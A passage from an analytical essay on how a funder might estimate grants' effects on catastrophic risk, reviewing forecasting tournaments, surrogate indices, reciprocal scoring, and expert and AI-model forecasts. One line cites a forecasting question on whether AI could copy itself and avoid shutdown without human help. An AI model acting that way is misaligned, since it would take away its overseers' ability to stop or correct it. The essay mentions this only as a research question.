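| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists were better at distinguishing the countries that became nuclear powers from those that didn't. On the 25-year questions, they gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, compared with 52% and 13% among non-specialists. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest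 that the physics and engineering of building a bomb give specialists firmer principles than political science offers on secession.

This is good evidence that people can predict some things in world politics 25 years ahead. But only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so most of the specialists' advantage comes from a few countries. Asking about the same country over three periods, or in both years, adds less information than the same number of forecasts about different countries would. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

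The scale was too coarse for rare events. Participants could answer only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and had to round anything below 0.05 down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, since a forecast of 4% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0016 instead of 0. But a funder concerned with catastrophes wants to know whether a risk is 4%, 0.4% or 0.04%, and all three become zero on this scale.

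A finer scale would record such differences, but it would still take many questions to show which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the events happens, it would take about 330 independent questions for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when the event happens, where f is the forecast probability. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 6.9, while their Brier scores would be nearly the same (0.98 and 0.998). The logarithmic score gives people a stronger reason not to dismiss a possible disaster, but the two forecasters' scores will differ noticeably only if a disaster happens.

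The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists had the better Brier score, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, and the specialists scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

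This reversal follows from how forecasts are scored, because whoever gives the lower probability scores better when nothing happens and worse when something does. We can observe only one history, so the score is weak evidence of who judged the danger correctly. The specialists' average forecast implied an 89% chance of 25 years without nuclear war, and the others' implied 82%, so the outcome favours the specialists by less than 1.1 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues say the true risk might have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war would have been about 28%.

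The two groups gave almost the same estimates for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%. Forecasts of this sort mostly reflect the forecaster's theory, and individual answers depended much more on a person's general view of nuclear deterrence than on their group. People who thought accidents and irrationality could easily break deterrence gave far higher estimates than people who thought it robust. The correlation between belief in robust deterrence and estimated risk over the century was −0.77.

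Forecasts can be more reliable where there is a long record of similar cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests six statistical models on long annual records of ten economic variables from many countries, and finds that some very simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning their stated ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. But a well-calibrated range can still be too wide to help much, and a funder would also need to know how a grant would shift it.

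### Predicting long-run effects from early results

Economists often have early results from a trial and want to know the long-run effect. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early results into one prediction of the long-run effect.

Suppose a charity gives cash to a random half of a group of poor families. Two years later, researchers have measured the children's schooling and the families' savings, but they want to know the effect on income after ten years. They begin with an older set of data on similar families whom someone followed for ten years. From it they estimate the average long-run outcome Y for a family with given early results S and background X:

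μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This function is the surrogate index. The researchers then use it to predict the ten-year income of every family in the new trial, and compare the two halves:

estimated long-run effect = average μ with cash − average μ without cash

For example, the older data might show that each extra month of schooling is associated with $20 more income a year, and each extra $100 of savings with $15 more. If the cash raised schooling by three months and savings by $200, its estimated effect on income is (3 × $20) + (2 × $15) = $90 a year.

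*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions the method needs. The first is that families in the trial who got the cash were otherwise similar to those who didn't, which random assignment normally ensures. The second, the surrogacy assumption, is that once we know the early results and a family's background, knowing whether it got the cash doesn't help us predict its later income. The third, the comparability assumption, is that the link between early results and later income is the same in the older data as in the trial.

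Surrogacy is most plausible when the whole effect passes through the early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business that offers customers discounts and wants to know whether they will stay. The discounts should affect later loyalty and revenue through what customers read or watch and how much they spend in the first months, which the business can measure. But if the cash in the charity's trial also let parents move to a city with better jobs, and nobody recorded the move, the surrogate index would miss that part of the effect.

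Surrogacy can also fail even when the whole effect passes through the early results. Ambitious parents may keep their children in school longer and help them find better jobs. Schooling would then be correlated with income in the older data partly because both reflect the parents' ambition. Predictions based on those data would overestimate how much a treatment raises income if it increases schooling without changing ambition. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this kind of hidden cause leads to overestimates. It also discusses the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the early results but worsens the long-run outcome. For example, a change to a website may increase use at first but drive more customers away later.

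*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine randomised trials in development economics that had run long enough to show the real long-run effects. It compared each effect, calculated directly from the long-run results, with a surrogate index estimate made without those results. It repeated the comparison with different early results, older data and ways of fitting the index.

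The surrogate index underestimated positive effects however Bernard and colleagues fitted it, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how much people in the trial differ from one another, so it can be used to compare effects on income, health and schooling. An error of 0.05 would make a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations look like 0.15. They suspect that important early results were missing and that the fitted index was itself biased. They found weak evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler programmes. They found no sign that it depended on how well the index predicted outcomes in the older data, so a good fit there does not guarantee a good estimate. They could not tell whether the bias grows with time.

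The estimates were also more precise than the real long-run results, with standard errors about half as large. Real incomes after ten years include a lot of luck, such as illnesses and lost jobs, which a prediction from the second year leaves out. A researcher with only a small trial might therefore prefer the biased estimate even if the long-run results were available.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That seems fair for programmes that resemble the nine they studied, but it could be dangerous for others. If the estimates are too low because early results are missing, the method probably shrinks every effect towards zero, which would make a harmful programme look less harmful than it is.

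The method can't estimate an effect on catastrophic risk, because the older data would have to include catastrophes. Suppose an analyst recorded, for every year since 1945, how quickly the world detected new pathogens and whether a pandemic ended civilisation. No pandemic did, so the surrogate index would be zero for every speed of detection, and so would the estimated benefit of every monitoring project.

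The analyst could instead use deaths in ordinary outbreaks. There have been hundreds of these, enough to estimate how much an earlier alarm reduces deaths. But the comparability assumption would then require the same relationship to hold for a pathogen designed to spread before its victims felt ill. For the AI test, surrogacy is the bigger problem. The early result would be the share of planted faults that the test catches, but the test could also make developers confident enough to release a system sooner. The index would leave out the effect of that earlier release because the share of faults caught doesn't measure it.

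Newer versions of the method relax some assumptions but need even more past data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses the average results of whole experiments instead of data on individual people, which makes surrogacy and comparability easier to satisfy. However, it requires at least as many past experiments with known long-run outcomes as there are early measurements, and usually far more. A large website that tests a new feature every week can collect that many, but nobody has even one past experiment that shows a project's long-run effect on the risk of a global catastrophe.

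### People's forecasts of trial results

People can make causal forecasts without a statistical model, and trials can be used to check them. Bernard found a way to check forecasts of long-run effects without waiting a decade. He chose seven trials that had published early results, typically from about two years in, and whose results from five to ten years in were due within months. Nobody outside the trials could know what had happened in the meantime, so predicting tenth-year results from second-year results meant forecasting eight years ahead.

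For *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), 511 academics, members of the public and experienced forecasters with good records on public prediction sites made 25,980 forecasts about the seven trials. In his proposal, Bernard called the last group superforecasters, a term for people who have accurately forecast questions that resolve within a few years. Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than the public. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on the main measure, a logarithmic score based on the whole range of effects a person thought possible, but their single best guesses were no closer to the truth. According to Bernard's report on Manifund, their advantage seems to have come largely from more realistic ranges, although every group was overconfident.

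Neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The study found no evidence that accuracy improved when randomly chosen participants received advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran. The comparison between academics and experienced forecasters rests on a small group of forecasters. Bernard hoped to recruit 30 at $50 an hour for about two hours each, but spent only $1,100 of his $3,000 budget, enough for around eleven people at that rate.

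A funder often needs to know only which of two projects is better. Otis tested whether experts can tell in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, using 9,295 forecasts by 863 academics about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, with outcomes such as vaccination, employment and household consumption. Individual experts identified the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time, and 92% of the time for pairs where the experiment showed a clearer difference. Averaging ten experts' forecasts achieved most of this gain, improving on individuals by 18 percentage points.

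If each expert had an independent 65% chance of being right about every pair, a majority of 30 would be right about 95% of the time. The real crowds were right less often, probably because experts share some mistakes and some pairs are much harder than others. The experiments also contain chance errors, so a crowd may sometimes have ranked two policies correctly and been marked wrong. Still, averaging ten opinions takes little effort, and few other changes to a funder's procedure have such a large measured benefit.

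The two alternatives in each of Otis's pairs aimed at the same outcome, so comparing them was like comparing two ways of sequencing sewage. Comparing the monitor with the AI test would be like asking the experts whether psychotherapy in Kenya does more good than a vaccination campaign in Sweden.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed a much broader collection: all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the results of studies before they come out. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the field made no difference to accuracy,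 and people who were more confident were less accurate.

Some people forecast well in study after study, so a funder could find good forecasters by tracking their accuracy, but not by asking who knows the field or who feels sure. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to people with good records and shrinking the forecasts to correct for optimism. For example, if forecasts in some area have averaged 0.2 standard deviations and the true effects 0.1, a funder should roughly halve the next forecast, much as analysts discount noisy estimates when they calculate cost-effectiveness.

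AI models can now make causal forecasts too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and had the models predict the effects without internet access. Vivalt tested each model only on studies whose results appeared after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that always predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that rule and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

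The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of the results fell inside the range, and the ranges tended to be widest for the results that were hardest to predict. A funder could use those ranges to decide which trials are worth running, since a funder learns less from a trial whose result is easy to predict.

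There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Vivalt kept 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions and dropped most of the others because the published papers had no matching result. The studies that remained, with detailed plans and clearly reported results, may be the easiest to forecast. She also can't rule out that a model saw some results in training, although the models still beat the average-effect rule after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones they had predicted best. She compared the models with simple rules, not with people answering the same questions.

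### From trials to catastrophes

One forecasting study comes close to research on catastrophic risk. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices carry out laboratory procedures in biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters and specialists predicted the trial's result and judged what different results would mean for biological risk. The trial could test their predictions of its result but not their judgements about the risk, because the risk depends on matters outside the trial, such as whether the novices' new skills would be enough to make a weapon and whether anyone would want to.

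The foundation could use the same approach for the early links in its chain. It could ask ten or more people how many days sooner the sewage monitor would raise the alarm, or how many more planted faults the AI test would catch than existing tests do. It could then average their answers, adjust for the usual optimism and check them against the results within a year or two. If it had more good applications than money, it could choose among them by lottery, and the unfunded teams would show what happens without a grant. Otis's results suggest that forecasts would be especially useful for ranking projects with the same goal.

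It is much less clear that people who forecast these results well would also be good at forecasting the effect on the hazard. Good forecasters have usually learned from their mistakes by practising on questions that resolve quickly. Nobody has had such practice with human extinction, including the superforecasters and specialists who estimated the probabilities of such disasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

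Effects on catastrophic risk are also far smaller than those in the trials. In the earlier example, a catastrophe had a 9.5% chance of happening within a century, and cutting the hazard by a tenth for ten years lowered that chance by only 0.09 percentage points. The best model in Vivalt's study typically had an error of 0.053 standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with a 9.5% probability is √(0.095 × 0.905), or about 0.29, so an error of that size would be about 1.6 percentage points, about 17 times as large as the effect.

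In practice, forecasters would know that a single project can't change the risk by much, and their errors would be smaller than that. But because every effect is close to zero, a forecaster who answered "almost no effect" for every application would be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point each time, and wouldn't help the foundation choose between them.

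## Asking experts for judgements that no event will check

Forecasts about 2100 will be scored far too late for the forecasters to learn from the results. A correct forecast of human extinction can't be rewarded at all, because no one would be alive to pay the prize. A forecaster who spends a week on such a question therefore earns no more than one who guesses.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This could be done for long-range scenarios and for judgements of how much a particular measure would reduce a risk, which is close to what the foundation needs to know.

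### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how forecasters could be rewarded for judgements that no event will check. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is. If the other group is careful and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to try to find the truth too.

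The method can also reward laziness. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer zero, they win. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. This is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with established reputations.

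Their mathematical model assumes that a forecaster cares about the truth as well as the prize. She chooses her forecast f to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for agreement, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

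f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If an expert thinks the others have unbiased information of the same kind as hers, her two estimates are equal, so she reports what she believes. A bigger prize then makes it worthwhile for her to gather better information.

The same formula shows how a shared error survives. Suppose she has good reason to put the chance of some disaster at 10%, but expects everyone else to say 2%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, her best forecast is (1 × 10% + 9 × 2%) / 10 = 2.8%. If nobody has noticed the error, everyone will honestly report 2% and collect the prize.

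Karger and colleagues reply that skilled forecasters have little reason to expect others like them to be biased, and that large teams rarely miss useful facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation applies to facts that anyone could look up, but it doesn't help if all 50 learned the same mistaken theory. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that forecasters could agree because they all rely on the same prominent paper.

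Karger and colleagues first tested the incentive on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the organisers would pick winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

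| Group | Error in the best guess | Error across the whole range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against what happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring made people's best guesses about as accurate as ordinary scoring did, though their ranges were slightly worse. But these questions looked less than four weeks ahead and had plenty of past data, so the superforecasters were a good guide to the truth. The experiment can't show whether they would be for questions about 2100.

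In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters used the method on a question nobody could check. They estimated how many people would die of COVID-19 in the United States, both overall and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together, they estimated that a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs.

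The teams agreed, but their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The error for 2020 was roughly twice the largest effect they had estimated for any policy.

The ranking may still have been useful, because every policy can prevent more deaths in a larger epidemic. Later studies also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among the single policies, but the orders studied were often less strict than the one in the question.

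### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

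These differences can change which research looks most valuable. In figures that readers quoted when discussing the announcement, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Ord's estimates of existential risk from the same sources over about the same period were 10%, 0.1% and roughly 3%. The superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, while Ord considered engineered pathogens about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's figures include permanent collapses without extinction, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

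According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers mostly paid for persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses of what other participants would say. They did this because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

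In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

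The format probably contributed too. Participants mostly exchanged written comments with people they didn't know. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Just over half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common. The specialists' median is therefore not a reliable guide to the views of biologists, nuclear scholars or AI researchers in general.

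The format in which people give a probability can also affect their estimates. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 1,000, than in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because specialists had already considered the risks and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect half as large on a logarithmic scale would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand, and a funder would care about a factor of ten.

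Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk, which could mean that the lower estimates are better. Hadshar, who helped write up the results, reports that skill at predicting others' forecasts, known as reciprocal scoring, correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but that the link with long-range accuracy is unclear. A typical view is also easier to predict if you hold it yourself, so people with unusual views could score badly whether or not they are right about the risk.

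### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

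Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

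Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

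| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models led to all four events. If we therefore treat them as one surprise and use the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the evidence favours the specialists by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent would give about 65 to 1. The evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether advanced AI would kill people.

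The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly, and that noise hides real correlations. But a funder can't use these results to choose between the specialists' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

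More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over two or three years still do so over eight.

### Looking for early signs

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive discussion with fewer people, which it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read, wrote and talked on video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

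The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the discussion. For example, three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

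Because of the remaining gap, a project that removed a hundredth of the AI risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points on the worried group's figure but by only 0.0012 points on the sceptics'. A funder's estimate of its value per dollar would therefore differ by a factor of about 170 depending on which group's figure they used, even if everyone agreed on how well the project worked.

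The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of how informative such a question could be. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will raise it to 29.7%. Her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one:

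0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, she could predict the direction in which she would change her mind, and should change it now. So she can't expect the question to lower her estimate, but she can expect it to move her estimate one way or the other. The average size of the move is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

We can also ask how much of her uncertainty the question would remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is its entropy:

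H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Her entropy is 0.811 now and would average 0.769 after the question resolves, about 5% lower. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero. This fits the institute's finding that at least half of the participants in each group had a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle's answer.

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer. If both give it the same chance of a yes, they can't expect it to narrow the gap, because each side's estimate will on average stay where it is. They need to disagree about the answer too, as in this invented example:

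| | Risk now | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | 19 points | | 19.5 points | 12 points |

If we use the average of their two forecasts, 35%, as the chance of a yes, the expected gap is 0.35 × 19.5 + 0.65 × 12, or about 14.6 points. Learning the answer would, on average, close almost a quarter of the disagreement.

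The best real question, which did much less, asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. For the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. Part of the reason is that the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The worried group's best questions tended to be about whether alignment research was succeeding, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither side would have changed its views much after learning about AI's economic effects, which people often argue about.

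The two groups agreed more about the distant future. When asked how likely a wider range of severe harms from AI was over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Their main disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Questions that resolve by 2030 are unlikely to settle this kind of difference.

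In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 24 specialists and superforecasters helped generate another 75 questions through structured interviews. A funder can use such questions to work out which evidence would be worth having, and so which studies to pay for. But an experiment, like an asteroid survey, can halve a worried person's estimate of a risk without lowering the risk itself, which falls only if someone acts differently because of the result.

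### Conditional forecasts of safeguards

A funder could ask more directly how likely a catastrophe is with and without a safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which looked at whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people cause epidemics. In the study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then re-estimated this chance for scenarios with more capable AI and for scenarios with safeguards.

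The median specialist put the epidemic risk at 0.3% a year, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. That rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The capabilities may not cause all of this fivefold increase, because a world in which AI is that good at virology probably also has better laboratory equipment and more people who know how to use it.

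The same problem can make a useful safeguard look harmful, for example when funders pay for a monitor because they are worried. Karger and colleagues make this point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying.

Suppose that by 2028 the world will be either dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, or calm, with a 0.2% risk. The chance of the dangerous world is 30%. A law that requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would halve the risk in either world. Governments would pass it in 80% of dangerous worlds but only 10% of calm ones. Most of the worlds with the law (77.4%) would then be dangerous, compared with only 8.7% of those without it. The correct conditional forecasts are

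with the law: 0.774 × 1% + 0.226 × 0.1% ≈ 0.80%

without the law: 0.087 × 2% + 0.913 × 0.2% ≈ 0.36%

The law halves the risk wherever governments pass it, although it seems to more than double the risk. To find its effect, we have to compare the same mix of worlds with and without it. The risk would be 0.74% if no government passed the law and 0.37% if every government did.

The bias can also go the other way. If careful governments pass the law and also inspect laboratories more often, conditional forecasts will make the law look more effective than it is, because they also reflect the effect of the inspections.

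Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. Forecasters then have no reason to treat the policy as evidence of how dangerous the world has become. The foundation could likewise ask what the risk would be if a coin toss decided whether the sewage monitor got its grant. This wording specifies the right quantity, but forecasters have to remember to ignore what they would normally infer from a grant.

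Evidence from a related experiment does seem to have brought forecasters closer together. After the trial of AI help for novices in the laboratory, the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results and one another's forecasts. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. Some of this may have been deference to the group, since they saw one another's forecasts as well as the results. The forecasters also thought that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That estimate links a measurable indicator to the hazard, but it is a conditional judgement, and no event will check it either.

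### Rating research areas directly

A funder can ask specialists which research helps most instead of building up an estimate from risks and safeguards. In 2020 the AI researcher Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it helped prevent existential catastrophe, and called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave an eight to interpretability, which tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs, and to work on holding AI systems and their makers accountable. He gave a one to research on making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions and to preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, which Christiano considered a necessary first step towards safe AI.

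Critch gave reasons that others could examine. He thought companies would work on robustness anyway because their products need it. He scored research on groups of interacting AI systems at only two, partly because it could help machines cooperate in ways that excluded people. He favoured work that shows a safety rule is technically achievable, because a company then can't easily dismiss the rule as impossible. Each judgement depends on what companies and governments will do, so a specialist who expects them to behave differently could reasonably reverse the ranking.

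His marks also have no unit, so an eight for interpretability doesn't mean that it removes eight times as much risk as robustness. He separately rated how neglected each area was, and a funder choosing where to add money has to combine the two ratings. Agent foundations, the theory of how agents make decisions, got three for helpfulness but eight for neglect. Multiplying the marks would lift it from seventh place to joint fourth, but nothing about the marks justifies multiplying them.

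*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction would reduce existential risk most, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. The specialists were most enthusiastic about interpretability, tests of AI systems' behaviour that don't examine their internals, and governance research.

It is hard to tell how far the 17 interviewees agreed, because they answered in their own words and interpreted the questions differently, and the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. If five people praised a research direction, the other 12 may have liked it too. The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several interviewees criticised. Still, the interviewer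 found the field more divided on many important questions than outsiders might think. The interviewees also had no consensus on the field's past mistakes. Some thought it had worsened the race between AI companies by supporting the leading ones, and some thought it had been wrong to call for a pause.

To measure agreement, a funder would have to give everyone the same list of projects and ask for a quantity, such as the share of AI risk that another hundred researcher-years of work on each project would remove. Two groups could then predict each other's medians. If the groups' answers differed by a factor of a hundred, the funder would know to rely little on either. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong, as the COVID-19 forecasts show.

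## Turning estimates into cost-effectiveness figures

Data, forecasts and expert judgement can each supply part of an estimate, such as how likely a pandemic is or whether airports would install a monitor. To compare grants, the foundation has to combine these parts into an estimate of each grant's effect per dollar. Most people who try this multiply a few rough numbers.

### Multiplying guesses

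For the sewage monitor, let R be the chance that a pandemic causes a global catastrophe during the years when airports might use the monitor. Let f be the share of that risk the monitor would remove if they did use it, s the chance that the team succeeds, u the chance that airports then adopt the result, and c the cost. The project might also backfire, with probability b, and add a share g to the risk:

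effect per dollar = R × (s × u × f − b × g) / c

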